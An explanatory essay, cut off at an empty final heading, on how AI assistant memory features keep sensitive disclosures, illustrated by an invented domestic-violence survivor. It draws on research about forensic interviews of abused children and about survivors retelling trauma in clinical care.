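# What AI assistants should remember of sensitive disclosures

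## What assistants remember, and what makes a disclosure sensitive

AI assistants such as OpenAI's ChatGPT, Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini are programs that answer questions and carry out tasks in ordinary language. Each runs on a large language model, which produces a reply from the text the company's software gives it. The model keeps no record of earlier conversations, so at first every new chat started from scratch. Since 2024 the companies have added memory, meaning information that an assistant carries from one conversation into later ones. ChatGPT got its first version in April 2024.

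People ask AI assistants for help with recipes and tax forms, but they also tell them things they have told almost nobody, such as abuse, a diagnosis, or a wish to die. If the assistant remembers a disclosure, the person doesn't have to repeat it, but other people may eventually read the stored record.

Ruth, an invented user, rents a flat from a housing association. In January she asks her assistant to help with a letter requesting a transfer. The first draft is weak, so she explains that her former partner beat her for four years and has found out where she lives. The next draft is better, and she sends it. Over the next year she uses the same account for help with a job application, her son's birthday party, a period of poor sleep and a post about her new home. Some of this happens on a kitchen tablet that her son and visiting relatives also use. She and the assistant never discuss what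 it should do with the information about her former partner.

### Where one message goes

Ruth's message starts out in the current conversation, which the software gives the model each time she writes, so a third draft can reflect something she said before the second. When she closes the window, the transcript stays in her account as a stored chat. ChatGPT users' chats stay there until they delete them, and OpenAI promises in *Chat and file retention in ChatGPT* to delete them permanently within 30 days after that, with exceptions for security and legal duties. Deleting a chat does not delete a file that the user or the assistant saved from it, so the finished letter can remain after the chat is gone.

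The assistant may also write a saved memory, a short note stored separately from the chat, such as "Ruth is seeking a housing transfer because of domestic violence." Users can ask for these notes, but Dash, Das and colleagues (2026), in *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait*, examined 2,050 saved memories from people who had donated their ChatGPT data and found that ChatGPT had created 96% of them without an explicit request. OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT* and Anthropic's *Use Claude's chat search and memory to build on previous context* both warn that deleting a chat may not delete the memory made from it.

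With a memory summary, the assistant instead keeps a running description of the user and rewrites it from past chats. OpenAI's *Dreaming*, which describes the version that ChatGPT adopted in June 2026, gives the example of "You're going to Singapore in July," which the assistant rewrites after July to say that the trip has happened. By summer, Ruth's January message might have become a line saying that she moved to get away from a violent former partner. The software, not Ruth, would have written that line, drawing on several conversations, and it may be hard to tell afterwards which ones.

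When a request seems to call for a search of past chats, the software looks through the stored transcripts and pulls out passages, so Ruth's original words can come back even if nothing about them was saved to memory.

Users seldom see the remaining copies. Companies keep safety records to catch danger or misuse, and OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) introduced what the company calls safety summaries: short factual notes about earlier signs of suicide, self-harm or harm to others, which it holds for a limited time and apart from ordinary memory. Ruth's account of past violence might not produce one. A message in March, when she hasn't slept and writes that she can't see the point of going on, probably could. Turning memory off does not turn this use off. Anthropic, for its part, keeps chats that its automated systems flag as breaking its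 usage policy for up to two years, and the scores those systems assign for up to seven, according to Anthropic's *How long do you store my data?*

Deleted information can also remain in logs, backups and databases. OpenAI may hold logs of deleted saved memories for up to 30 days. Google has people review a sample of chats and keeps those chats, detached from the user's account, for up to three years even if the user deletes the originals, according to its *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice* (2026). *Forget the Lineage* (2026) describes deleted rows that remain in the unused parts of a database file and old entries that stay in search indexes. It also found that mem0, a memory component that developers build into their own assistants, copies the text of a memory into a history table when deleting it.

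### How an old message reaches a new answer

The simplest method is for the software to paste all the stored notes into the model's input. *PersistBench* (Pulipaka, Chen and colleagues, 2026) writes this as $p = [M \,\|\, q]$, where $M$ is the whole set of notes, $q$ is the user's new question, and $p$ is the joined text that the model receives. The notes come first, often as a plain list, and this design doesn't sort them by relevance. When Ruth asks for party games for ten-year-olds, the note about her former partner sits above the question, and it stays out of the answer only if the model doesn't use it. *PersistBench* calls it cross-domain leakage when a note from one part of a person's life improperly shapes an answer about another part, where it has no bearing. The definition allows the model to use such a note when it is relevant. If Ruth wants to put the party's address on a public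 invitation, for example, the note about her former partner matters a good deal.

The alternative is retrieval, in which the software gives the model only the stored passages closest in meaning to the new question. To find them, it converts each passage and the question into lists of numbers, called embeddings, which are similar when the meanings are similar. This gives the model less text to process, but similarity is a poor guide to what Ruth needs. A question about curtains for the new flat resembles a chat about housing, while a question about listing her employer on a public profile hardly does, even though that is where a reminder of the danger would help.

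Either way, the assistant's answer becomes part of the record. If the assistant mentions the violence while planning the party, the party chat now contains it too. *Eternal Sunshine of the Spotless Mind* (2026) demonstrates the consequence in working assistants. A fact that the user had removed from saved memories remained in the chat, and deleting the user's own message did not fully remove it either, because the assistant's replies still contained it.

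### What makes a disclosure sensitive

A sensitive disclosure is something a person confides that could hurt them if someone repeated, leaked or misused it. The same words can be sensitive or not, depending on who might read them.

European data protection law instead classifies data by subject. It gives stricter protection to special-category data, which covers health, sex life and sexual orientation, racial or ethnic origin, religious and philosophical beliefs, political opinions, trade union membership, and genetic and some biometric data. A list like this is easier to apply than a forecast of harm, and companies can build settings around it, but it fits Ruth's situation badly. Her sleeplessness is health data, and the injuries she describes would be too, but violence by a former partner isn't listed by name. Her new address, the fact he would most like to have, is ordinary personal data.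 The list also includes things that few people would mind sharing. In *Claude's memory works everywhere, and you decide what's in it*, Anthropic uses a gluten allergy as its example of why someone might let Claude store sensitive topics. By contrast, one of the saved memories that Dash and colleagues quote records a user's fear of failure in career decisions, which falls in none of the legal categories, though few people would want an employer to see it.

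Contextual integrity, a theory of privacy from the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum, explains the mismatch better than either definition. It holds that information flows properly when it follows the norms of the setting in which someone shared it. The theory describes a flow by the kind of information, its sender, its recipient, the person it is about, and the transmission principle, which is the condition under which the information moves. Ruth told the assistant about the violence so that it could write one letter. In *When Disability Disclosure Travels*, Taheri, Carrington and colleagues (2026) interviewed 12 disabled users of AI assistants in the United States. They argue that memory changes the transmission principle by making what a person said once, for one task, available to every later task.

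The interview participants also had different ideas of who receives a disclosure. Some thought of themselves as talking to a helper that doesn't judge, others to a company that stores data, and the second group disclosed less. With Ruth's kitchen tablet, whoever is holding it is also a recipient. One participant in the study, who used a sibling's paid account, wanted to control only who could get into it and was otherwise happy for the assistant to remember everything.

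That preference makes sense because people face re-disclosure without memory. They have to repeat something sensitive when the listener did not keep it or pass it on. Seven of the 12 participants welcomed memory because it spared them this. Taheri and colleagues point out that for people who type slowly, repetition is an access problem as well as a nuisance. But another participant used ChatGPT without an account and deliberately explained their conditions afresh in every session so that it could never build up a picture of them. Re-disclosure is a harm when the person has no choice in it, but some people may accept it to avoid being remembered.

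### Keeping, using and mentioning

Even if Ruth wants the assistant to remember what she told it, that doesn't settle what it may do with the information. *Before Bringing It Up* (Guo, He and Quan, 2026), a study of people who use chatbots for company and role-play, separates three permissions: to keep a piece of information, to use it in a particular context, and to make that use explicit. One interviewee was happily singing karaoke when her chatbot companion asked if she was okay, two days after she had been in a low mood. She might well have agreed to let it remember the low mood, but she didn't welcome the question.

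In November Ruth asks for help with a post showing her new living room. If the assistant has permission only to keep her January disclosure, it only writes the post. If it may also use the disclosure silently, it suggests cropping out the street sign and switching off the location tag. If it may mention the disclosure too, it adds that her former partner might see the picture. If her son is reading over her shoulder, he would see her former partner mentioned only in this last case.

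But silent use has its own problems. Guo and colleagues argue that "implicit use is still use", so asking an assistant not to raise a subject doesn't give it permission to use the information covertly. An attentive relative would also wonder why the advice kept returning to locks and addresses. And Ruth can't correct an influence she can't see. One of Taheri's participants wanted the assistant to announce when it was drawing on an earlier disclosure, and why. That would help Ruth on her own phone but could expose her in the kitchen. The assistant could ask first, but the question itself can give the secret away, so Guo and colleagues want it worded in a way that doesn't reveal the content.

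Product controls combine these permissions in ways that are easy to misread. ChatGPT's "Don't mention this again" option makes the assistant less likely to bring the information up but leaves the source in place. Finer controls may not prevent the confusion. In *What a Memory Preview Cannot Tell You*, Tonni and Shahid (2026) had 20 classmates and friends choose how far an assistant could use one remembered purchase, a desk, in later recommendations, then showed them a short preview of the rule. Ten of the 20 mispredicted or were unsure about at least one of two later uses. This was a tiny, hurried pilot with no comparison group, but a desk purchase is about as simple a case as one could test.

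### Between total recall and total forgetting

An assistant can keep Ruth's disclosure in several forms, and each leaves her something different to repeat.

| Option | What the assistant holds | What Ruth has to tell again |
|---|---|---|
| Full account | Her own words from January, with the four years and how he found her | Nothing |
| Summary | "Safety risk from a former partner; asked for a transfer" | The details, if a later letter needs them |
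| Bare instruction | "Never put my address in anything public" | The reason, whenever the reason matters |
| Expiry date | Any of these, until a set day or event | Everything, after that |
| Deletion | Nothing, if the deletion works | Everything, from the next chat on |

The full account would help Ruth most if the housing association refuses and she has to appeal, but it is also the worst version for anyone else to find. A summary exposes less, but a model has to choose its words. Guo's interviewees disliked having a few remarks treated as a fixed trait. One complained that the companion treated them as introverted in every situation. An assistant that stored "domestic violence victim" could likewise treat Ruth as one in every conversation.

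A bare instruction, such as "do not ask about my father", tells the assistant how to behave and leaves out the story. People already talk to assistants like this. When asked whether they had told one about their disability, six of Taheri's 12 participants first described an instruction, such as avoiding stray punctuation because of a screen reader, rather than a diagnosis. But an instruction without a reason is hard to extend. For example, it is unclear whether the one about the father covers a family medical history form. One participant gave the diagnosis along with the request because the request made no sense to people without it. A bare instruction also still reveals something, because an outsider who reads the one about the father will guess that something happened with him.

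Expiry dates suit disclosures about temporary things. One of Guo's interviewees didn't want a temporary mood kept at all, but said that if the companion had to remember it, "one week is enough". A participant in Taheri's study preferred to tie the limit to an event, so that the assistant would forget a project once it ended. Google already deletes stored Gemini chats after 18 months unless the user picks another period. For Ruth, any fixed date is a guess, because a refusal could arrive after the account she needs to answer it is gone.

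Deletion is the hardest of these to be sure of. *Graph-Based Personalized Memory for LLM Agents* (2026) distinguishes it from forgetting, which makes a memory less likely to surface but leaves some version of it in storage. The two can look identical to the user. *Can an AI Assistant Really Forget?* (2026) notes that when an assistant says it doesn't remember something, the information may be gone or the assistant may just be avoiding it. Information that someone could still recover after a deletion request is called deletion residue, and the user has to remove much of it by hand. To remove a remembered fact, OpenAI tells users to check the memory summary, saved memories, regular and archived chats, the file library and any connected apps. Ruth would have to find what she wrote in January in each of those places, and probably reread it to make sure she had the right thing.

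## Research on interviewing victims and witnesses

Child-abuse investigators were trying to reduce how often children had to repeat their disclosures decades before AI assistants existed. In the United States, a child who reported abuse might describe it to a police officer, then a social worker, then a doctor, because each agency ran its own inquiry. Many of these conversations were forensic interviews, which gather a victim's or witness's account for use as evidence. *Contemporary child forensic interviewing* (2016) describes how interviewers with little training often questioned children in front of parents and siblings, in police stations, courthouses, cars and cafeterias.

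Critics complained that repeatedly interviewing a child about abuse distressed the child. They also said it spoiled the evidence, because a child who keeps hearing the same question may decide that the first answer was wrong and change it. Both complaints seemed to call for fewer interviews, ideally a single one that everybody could use.

### One interview for everyone

The American version of this idea is the children's advocacy centre, which dates from the 1980s. Cross, Jones and colleagues (2008) write in *Evaluating Children's Advocacy Centers' Response to Child Sexual Abuse* that the centres are meant to reduce the stress on abused children. One trained interviewer talks with the child in a private room, while the police officer and the social worker watch through a one-way mirror or over closed-circuit television. Many centres also record the interview. The centres' membership organisation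 grew from 22 centres in 1992 to more than 650 in 2007.

Iceland developed a similar institution, the Barnahus or "children's house", which then spread across northern Europe, according to *Forensic Perspectives on Child Sexual Abuse Disclosure in Greece*. France has since adapted the approach for its hospitals. *And Then He Hit Me*, a study of interviews with preschool children, explains how Norway's 11 houses work. A specially trained interviewer questions the child on video. The suspect's lawyer watches live from elsewhere in the building and supplies questions for the interviewer. The court later plays the recording as the child's testimony, so the child doesn't have to appear there or face cross-examination.

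England and Wales reached a similar arrangement through legislation. A 1991 Act let courts play a child's recorded interview in place of the child's opening evidence. A 1999 Act also provided for recording the cross-examination before trial, though this took about twenty years to become available in every Crown Court.

In all these countries, the people who need the child's account can watch it or play it back, so the child doesn't have to repeat it to each of them. Memory gives Ruth a similar benefit, because the assistant can look up in November what she told it in January.

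### How many interviews there were

Reformers used to say that abused children went through 11 or 12 interviews. According to Cross, Jones and colleagues in *Child forensic interviewing in Children's Advocacy Centers* (2007), nobody seems to have had data to support that figure. *Do we need to rethink guidance on repeated interviews?* (La Rooy, Katz and colleagues, 2010) still gives 11 as one estimate of the average.

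Cross and colleagues used case records to compare four well-established advocacy centres with communities in the same states that had none. The records covered 1,069 cases of alleged child sexual abuse. Across the whole sample, 95% of the children had no more than two forensic interviews. Children averaged 1.42 interviews at the centres and 1.29 in the comparison communities. Much of that gap came from Charleston, where the centre averaged 1.62 and its comparison community 1.17. Only the Huntsville centre averaged significantly fewer interviews than its comparison community, a difference of about one interview for every eight children.

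The centres did change how investigators worked. Police and social workers investigated jointly in 81% of the centres' cases, compared with 52% elsewhere, and interviewers taped interviews in 52% of the centres' cases, compared with 17% elsewhere. Cross and colleagues advised the centres to advertise their coordination and say less about the number of interviews.

The reform may have succeeded so widely that the comparison communities had changed too. By then, experts had been warning about redundant interviews for over twenty years, and some of those communities already ran joint investigations. It is also possible that long strings of interviews had never been common. The earlier data are too limited to tell. For example, a 1987 survey of 49 victims found that three interviews was the most common number, but the number ranged from one to 40.

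The count by Cross and colleagues also excludes the child's first disclosure to a parent, teacher or friend, and anything the child said to a therapist for treatment. A child with one forensic interview on file might therefore have told the story four times. Similarly, even if Ruth's assistant remembers everything, she may still have to tell the housing officer, the school and her doctor.

### Whether the retelling caused the distress

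*System Intervention Trauma to Child Sexual Abuse Victims Following Disclosure* (Henry, 1997) is the study most directly relevant to distress. It covered 90 sexually abused young people aged 9 to 19, from three counties that handled such cases in contrasting ways. The number of interviews and whether they had a professional they trusted both predicted their trauma scores, while testifying in court and removal from home did not.

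Henry's summary of his 1994 dissertation, *Societal System Intervention Trauma to Child Sexual Abuse Victims Following Disclosure*, gives the size of the effect. It seems to describe the same 90 people, who had gone through an average of 2.5 investigative interviews. The number of interviews had a correlation of 0.28 with scores on a checklist of trauma symptoms, so it accounted for about 8% of the variation in scores. Trust was associated with lower scores about as strongly, with a correlation of −0.24.

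This correlation could arise even if the interviews did no harm. Henry measured symptoms once, after the children had disclosed and the authorities had intervened. Investigators may interview a child more often when the abuse was worse or harder to establish, and that child might have scored higher even after a single interview. Henry found that age, year of disclosure and testifying did not explain the link, but he does not list the severity of the abuse among his controls.

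Of Henry's participants, 84% said the hardest part of the investigative interview was having to tell the details, and 37% picked the initial interview as the most difficult part of everything the authorities did, twice as many as chose any other part. If much of the distress comes from the first telling, better records can't remove it. Still, 83% said they were glad they had told and would do so again. Some may have said this out of politeness, since Henry supervised child protection workers in one of the three counties and carried out nearly all the study's interviews himself.

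After forty years of advocacy centres, research has not settled whether they spare children distress. *Approaches to Assessment and Intervention with Children and Young People*, a review of reviews, reports that Herbert and Bromfield found 27 studies of the model, most of which looked at criminal justice outcomes and not at the children's wellbeing. It is plausible that repeated official questioning adds to a child's distress, but the direct evidence is weak. That evidence also concerns questioning by investigators, not the retelling that a therapist might ask for as part of treatment.

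### What a second telling adds

The complaint about evidence has held up less well. People rarely report everything they remember at the first attempt, and they often recall something new at the second, which psychologists call reminiscence. La Rooy and colleagues describe laboratory studies in which people learned lists of words or sets of pictures and then recalled them several times. People kept recalling new items on later attempts, and they recalled more of them when there were gaps between attempts than when they spent the same total time on recall without a break. Each search of memory may start from different cues, and the first account can act as a cue for the second. In one of La Rooy and colleagues' cases, a 14-year-old girl realised after going home from an interview that she had left out a whole incident, and she gave a second interview the next day.

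Hershkowitz and Terner (2006), in *The Effects of Repeated Interviewing on Children's Forensic Statements of Sexual Abuse*, measured the effect in real investigations. Israeli investigators interviewed 40 children aged 6 to 13 who had each reported a single incident involving someone outside the family. The interviewers followed a structured protocol that starts with open questions, such as "Then what happened?", and moves to narrower ones only when the open ones yield nothing more. After the children had spent half an hour drawing, the same interviewer asked them to tell everything again as if for the first time. Researchers counted every relevant detail in the transcripts, classing it as central if the story would change without it and peripheral if it wouldn't, like the colour of someone's clothes.

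| Average number of details per child | Central | Peripheral | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| In the first interview | 209 | 109 | 318 |
| Repeated in the second | 85 | 31 | 116 |
| Left out of the second | 124 | 78 | 202 |
| New in the second | 45 | 30 | 75 |

The second interview added 75 new details to the first interview's 318, an increase of nearly a quarter. But the children repeated little more than a third of what they had said half an hour earlier. The second account alone therefore contains about half of the details reported across both interviews, while the first contains about four-fifths. Forgetting probably doesn't explain this after so short a break. The investigators asked fewer questions the second time because the children were tired, and some children saw no point in repeating themselves, giving replies such as "you know that" and "I already told you".

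Hershkowitz and Terner had no independent record of the incidents, so they couldn't check whether the new details were true. Researchers can check accuracy when they stage an event or observe a real one. Across the studies that La Rooy and colleagues review, about 90% of the new information was accurate when the second interview came within about two days, but only about 50% was accurate after months or years. A second interview is therefore much more useful when it happens early. A similar study by Katz and Hershkowitz, *Repeated Interviews With Children Who Are the Alleged Victims of Sexual Abuse*, found an even larger gain than Hershkowitz and Terner did, with 56 children reporting 58% new relevant details when the interviewer invited them to tell the story again.

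La Rooy and colleagues conclude that investigators should interview alleged victims more than once, as long as they rely on open questions. Their four illustrative cases, picked from 100, can't show how often repeated interviews help, but the experiments behind the argument are solid. Norwegian practice has also moved in this direction. The national method for interviewing preschoolers, as described in *Children's Elaboration of Forensically Relevant Information in Response to Invitations*, typically spreads the questions about the alleged event over several sessions with breaks. Interviewers no longer aim for a single sitting, though the child still tells the story to the same people in the same building.

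### What leading questions add

The fear of repeated interviews came partly from the day-care abuse cases of the 1980s, in which interviewers questioned small children many times and pressed them towards particular answers. Quas, Malloy and colleagues (2007), in *Developmental Differences in the Effects of Repeated Interviews and Interviewer Bias*, describe a 2002 experiment on such questioning. Children went through five highly suggestive interviews about a set of events, including an unpleasant one that had never happened. By the end of the interviews, 75% of the children agreed that it had happened.

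This could happen because each interview makes the invented event more familiar, and a young child may mistake that familiarity for having been there. The child may also take a repeated question as a sign that the adult wants a different answer. An interviewer who says only "tell me what happened" can avoid both problems, because that prompt doesn't supply details for the child to absorb or hint at an answer.

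In most of the early experiments, however, interviewers both questioned the children repeatedly and misled them, so the results couldn't show which of the two caused the harm. To separate them, Quas and colleagues had 75 children, aged three or five, play alone in a room. Some then had three weekly interviews, and the others had a single interview after three weeks. For half of each group, the interviewer began by saying that the child's parent had mentioned a man who played there too. The interviewers then asked all the children the same questions, including misleading ones such as "That man wore a magic cape, didn't he?"

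Children who met the biased interviewer once, three weeks after playing, made the most errors. Those who met her three times did no worse than children with a neutral interviewer. Overall, children interviewed once answered 29% of the direct questions wrongly, against 18% for children interviewed three times. This doesn't prove that repetition protects people. The children with three interviews had their first after only a week, when they still remembered the room well, and that early interview may have helped them more than the number of interviews did. The false detail was also a stranger added to a real afternoon, which may be easier to reject than an entirely invented event presented as fact in five interviews.

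Even so, the experiment makes it hard to see the number of interviews as the problem. Goodman and Quas reviewed this research in *Repeated Interviews and Children's Memory* (2008) and concluded that when and how adults interview children matters at least as much for accuracy as how often. Courts have been slower to make this distinction. La Rooy and colleagues point to a 2008 decision in which the US Supreme Court listed repetition itself among suggestive techniques.

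### What written notes leave out

Investigators who want to avoid repeating a question need a good record of the first answer. Before recording was routine, that record was usually the interviewer's notes. *Accuracy of investigators' verbatim notes of their forensic interviews* (Lamb, Orbach and colleagues, 2000) compared notes from 20 interviews with children to audiotapes of the same interviews. The investigators took the notes during the interviews and intended them to be verbatim, but left out 25% of the relevant details the children gave and 57% of what they had said to the children.

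The missing questions may be the more serious loss, because a reader needs to know whether the child volunteered a detail or merely agreed to it when asked a leading question. Lamb and colleagues found that the notes linked only 44% of the details to the right kind of question. Investigators tended to attribute details to more open questions than the ones they had asked, which made their interviews look better than they had been.

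A saved memory has the same weakness by design, because it records a conclusion about the user and drops the exchange that produced it. Suppose Ruth writes in March that she is tired of everything, the assistant asks if she has thought about ending her life, and she answers "I suppose so, sometimes". A note that she "has suicidal thoughts" is a fair summary, but it would read the same if she had opened the conversation by announcing a plan to end her life.

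### When two accounts differ

Investigators who know about reminiscence expect a second account to differ from the first, but officials who have to decide whether to believe someone often take the difference as a sign of lying. This can have serious consequences for asylum applicants, who may have no documents or witnesses, so the decision can rest on whether their story seems credible. At the time of the study *Discrepancies in autobiographical memories* (Herlihy, Scragg and Turner, 2002), British guidelines warned that discrepancies and "the addition of new claims of mistreatment may affect credibility" and allowed officials to use them as a reason for refusal.

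Herlihy and colleagues tested the assumption on 39 refugees from Kosovo and Bosnia who had no reason to invent anything, because Britain had already admitted them as members of a group without asking for their individual stories. The researchers interviewed each refugee twice, between 3 and 32 weeks apart. Both times, they asked the same 15 questions about one traumatic event and similar questions about one ordinary event. They calculated the discrepancy rate by dividing the number of details that had changed or were new in the second interview by the number of details in the first.

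All 39 refugees gave accounts that differed between the two interviews. They averaged about one discrepancy for every three original details (a rate of 0.32), and the highest rate was 0.65. One man said in one interview that the military police had slapped his group around, and in the other that the police had beaten them badly. Herlihy and colleagues suggest that he may simply have been in a different mood. Other participants had lived through several similar events and may have described a different one the second time, or combined two. Discrepancies were more common in details that the refugees rated as peripheral.

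Among participants with severe symptoms of post-traumatic stress, those who waited longer between interviews gave more discrepant accounts, with a correlation of 0.70, but the others showed no such pattern. Herlihy and colleagues hadn't predicted this and warn that it could be a chance finding. If it holds, long delays between asylum interviews make the most traumatised applicants look less honest than others. The National Elf Service's *Asylum seekers are penalised for inconsistent narratives*, a later commentary, also argues that officials should not reject a claim just because the interviews differ.

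Children who lie may even be more consistent than children who tell the truth. In *Repeated Questions, Deception, and Children's True and False Reports of Body Touch*, Quas, Davis and colleagues (2007) found that children they had told to lie about being touched stuck to the lie when questioned repeatedly. Children who had been touched and said so were the most inconsistent. But La Rooy and colleagues cite a survey in which 29% of jurors believed that inconsistencies in a child's report of sexual abuse show that it is false.

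A stored first account can therefore affect its author in ways they may not expect. Any later account can fail to match it, even one that is fuller and more accurate. Incomplete notes make this worse, because if they omit a quarter of the details, a person who says the same thing twice can seem to have added something the second time. A recording prevents that and lets anyone reviewing it later see how the questions shaped the answers, but it also preserves in full the real differences between accounts.

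### What carries over to an assistant

Investigators look for detail because a court may have to decide whether something happened. Ruth's assistant only had to write a letter, so it did not need to establish that her former partner beat her. Most of the peripheral detail that a skilled interviewer tries to bring out would have added little to the letter and given a stranger more to read. In everyday use, then, there is little reason for a second, fuller account. If the housing association turns her down, the assistant can start from a line about the risk from a former partner and ask only for what the appeal requires.

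The case against needless repetition applies to AI assistants too, but Henry's correlation doesn't. It comes from abused children questioned by officials, so it can't be used to estimate how much an adult suffers when she has to type something twice. The Israeli children's "I already told you" is probably a better guide. People who confide something expect the listener to remember it, and Cross and colleagues note that a child who has to repeat a disclosure may conclude that nobody believed it. Ruth is unlikely to think the software doubts her, but she could reasonably feel that what she said wasn't worth telling. No form of memory would have made the January message easier to write.

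An assistant with memory can also give a person a finished version of her own story, which interviewers learn not to do. Suppose Ruth has described four years of violence by a man she never married, and the memory summary calls it "a four-year abusive marriage". If she asks for help with a witness statement and the assistant drafts it from the summary, the draft will wrongly say that she was married. We can't infer from experiments on three-year-olds that she would come to believe this, but she might miss the error and sign the statement, and a lawyer could ask her about it a year later. For this one task, the assistant can follow the interviewers' method almost unchanged. It should begin with an open question, keep her wording, and leave its stored version out of the draft until she has finished her own account.

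Outside such tasks, it rarely matters if her accounts differ. If Ruth writes "four years" in January and "five years" in June, an assistant that points this out is treating her like an asylum applicant when she only wants a letter about a flat. It can use the newer figure, or ask if the letter depends on it. Storing the accounts is harder. Keeping both versions with their dates is accurate, but makes it easier for a hostile reader to compare them. Merging them hides the difference and may preserve the wrong figure. A short note without durations, dates or places avoids most of these problems because it leaves out the details that tend to change between tellings.

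The investigators responded to poor notes by keeping everything, which is the part of their practice that transfers worst to AI assistants. A Barnahus recording exists for one case, and the people who watch it have a role in that case. Ruth's transcript is in an account she also uses for recipes and job applications, on a tablet her relatives pick up. If she ever needs evidence, a statement she makes for that purpose and leaves with a solicitor will probably serve her better than a year of chats.

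## Clinical and survivor studies of retelling

Besides investigators, Ruth may have to tell a nurse, a psychologist or a housing officer about her former partner. They need to know how to help her, whether or not a court would accept her account. Most research on these conversations consists of interviews with small groups, which describe in detail what telling was like for those people but can't establish how common each reaction is. Larger studies and randomised trials mainly cover retelling arranged for research, as therapy or soon after an accident.

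### What trauma-informed care requires

Trauma-informed care means running a service so that it doesn't add to the harm of past trauma. It isn't a treatment, and both receptionists and psychiatrists can practise it. The best-known version comes from the Substance Abuse and Mental Health Services Administration (SAMHSA, 2014), the US government's agency for mental health and addiction services, and starts from four assumptions. Staff in a trauma-informed organisation realise how widespread trauma is and that people can recover from it. They recognise its signs, build this knowledge into policy and practice, and try not to retraumatise people, which means setting off the old distress again. *Trauma-Informed Approach*, a text on the same framework, justifies it on the grounds that how survivors fare depends on the setting in which they receive treatment as well as on the treatment itself.

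SAMHSA then sets out six principles: safety; trustworthiness and transparency; peer support from people who have lived through trauma; collaboration and mutuality, which means reducing power differences between staff and the people they serve; empowerment, voice and choice; and attention to cultural, historical and gender issues.

None of the six principles limits how often a service may ask for someone's story, but they affect how it should ask. A nurse who follows them asks in private, explains why she needs to know, and accepts a refusal. To be transparent, she says what she is writing down and who will read it, and to respect the person's choice, she asks before passing it on. These demands can conflict. If the nurse sends Ruth's account ahead to the housing officer without asking, she spares Ruth a retelling but takes away her decision about whether to tell him at all.

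### Distress at telling it again

People who work with survivors often say that making them retell their stories does harm. *Trauma-and-Violence-Informed Care for Victim-Survivors of Domestic, Family and Sexual Violence* (Davies, Satyen and Toumbourou, 2025) combined 29 studies of 694 service providers in seven countries, including shelter workers, midwives and hotline staff. Providers raised continuity of care in nine of the studies. They said that without it, survivors had to tell their stories many times, and one warned that recalling trauma "can be re-victimizing". They wanted a single point of access and the same worker at each visit. These are the views of staff, who see many survivors but may not know what each of them minds most. Nine is also only the number of studies in which continuity came up, and providers discussed empathy in 24.

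Survivors' accounts of the repetition are more mixed. Dosdale, Bevan and Skarparis (2026), in *Living through disclosure*, interviewed eight women and one man who had told a nurse in the UK about a sexual assault, between ten months and nine years earlier. One participant, whom they call Sarah, had to disclose it "to 3 people in one visit" and found this emotionally difficult. Jack said he felt more ashamed and disappointed with himself each time. Anne told a police officer what had happened, told it again so the police could write it down, and then told a nurse. By then the words came easily, but the questions made her feel someone was trying to trick her.

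Anne complained about suspicion as much as repetition, and the fear of not being believed came up in all the interviews. Even a single disclosure could do harm if the listener reacted badly. Holly's nurse told her there would be no point in going to the police, and Holly described a shame that stopped her from telling anyone else. The conversation became easier for Vicky, Jack and Sally once the nurse proved to be kind, though Jack also found the repetition shaming.

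Distress can also come after the listener has gone. Rojas-Alcayaga, Herrera and colleagues (2025), in *Psychological Experiences of Ocular Trauma and Traumatic Dental Injury Victims*, interviewed 18 people whose eyes, teeth or jaws the Chilean police had injured during the protests of 2019 and 2020. One had told the story at most rehabilitation appointments so that staff could help. The topic felt "cold" at the time, but that night the same dreams came back and the patient woke up crying and screaming. Staff who judged by what they saw at the appointment would have thought the conversation had gone well.

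Rojas-Alcayaga and colleagues distinguish such retellings from reminders that need no words, such as the sound of a dental drill. They call it revictimisation when treatment makes someone feel like a victim again, and link it to having to repeat the story and to how staff behave. They conclude that the risk depends mainly on the relationship with staff and how well staff handle the patient's expectations. Eighteen interviews can't establish that, and the researchers acknowledge that their sympathy with the protesters influenced how they read the interviews. But the conclusion fits what the British survivors said about their nurses.

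### The same question, opposite reactions

The best evidence that people differ comes from a group with unusually similar histories. Tran, Fozouni and colleagues (2021), in *Factors influencing utilization and perception of health care*, interviewed 116 Yazidi women who had survived the Islamic State's 2014 attack on their home region in northern Iraq. They had spent an average of 6.8 months in captivity before a German state programme resettled them, and 93% had enough symptoms for a probable diagnosis of post-traumatic stress disorder.

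Some of the women said that talking to a psychologist brought everything back. One felt as if she had experienced violence again, and another got a headache from the questions and refused to return. Others felt better immediately. One told the staff things she could tell nobody else and said, "I pour my troubles out, and I get relieved." Of the 80 women who had seen a psychologist, 61% called the contact helpful and 29% unhelpful, but these ratings covered everything the psychologist did, including advice and practical support.

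One woman disliked psychologists who asked her to tell her story from the beginning, which made her sad. But she spoke warmly of a man who visited every week, asked no questions and made flowers with the women. She wanted company and help, and could have both without telling her story. Tran and colleagues recommend that clinicians find out at the first meeting whether a patient fears talking about the past, and explain that care doesn't always require it.

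Never asking also carries risks. *Uncovering re-traumatization experiences of torture survivors in somatic health care* (Schippert, Grov and Bjørnnes, 2021) reviewed eight studies covering 290 refugees, asylum seekers and survivors of war. Some said they felt sick for days after telling a doctor what had happened to them, while others regretted that no doctor had asked. One thought the doctor should raise the subject because it was hard for a patient to bring up. The review treats all these people as torture survivors, although several of the studies recruited refugees more broadly, so it can't show how reactions to torture differ from reactions to war or fleeing.

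The review also found that some people kept quiet because what they said would be recorded. One woman feared "a medical record that later could be used against me", and other patients worried that staff would label them mentally ill. A promise that they would only have to tell it once would have made disclosure more frightening for them, because it would have meant that someone was keeping what they said.

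### Wanting staff to know already

*An Integrative Review Exploring Womens' Experiences of Retraumatization Within Perinatal Services* (Gordon, Hunter and colleagues, 2024) covers 15 studies of pregnancy and birth among women with histories of rape or sexual abuse. Internal examinations, the positions staff put them in, and the loss of control made women relive the abuse. In two of the studies, one Norwegian and one Australian, many women said it would have helped if staff had known their history beforehand.

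A midwife who knows about a patient's abuse can ask permission before touching her or offer her another position without mentioning the abuse. In one of the American studies, survivors of sexual trauma preferred staff to use encouraging language and avoid speaking openly of rape. In the terms Guo and colleagues apply to chatbots, these women wanted staff to keep and use the information but not mention it.

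Women in both studies were imagining care they hadn't received, so their answers can't show how it would have felt to meet a stranger who already knew their history. The stranger would also know only if someone had asked earlier, and in another study in the review, obstetricians had detected fewer than a quarter of the abuse histories.

### The label that sticks

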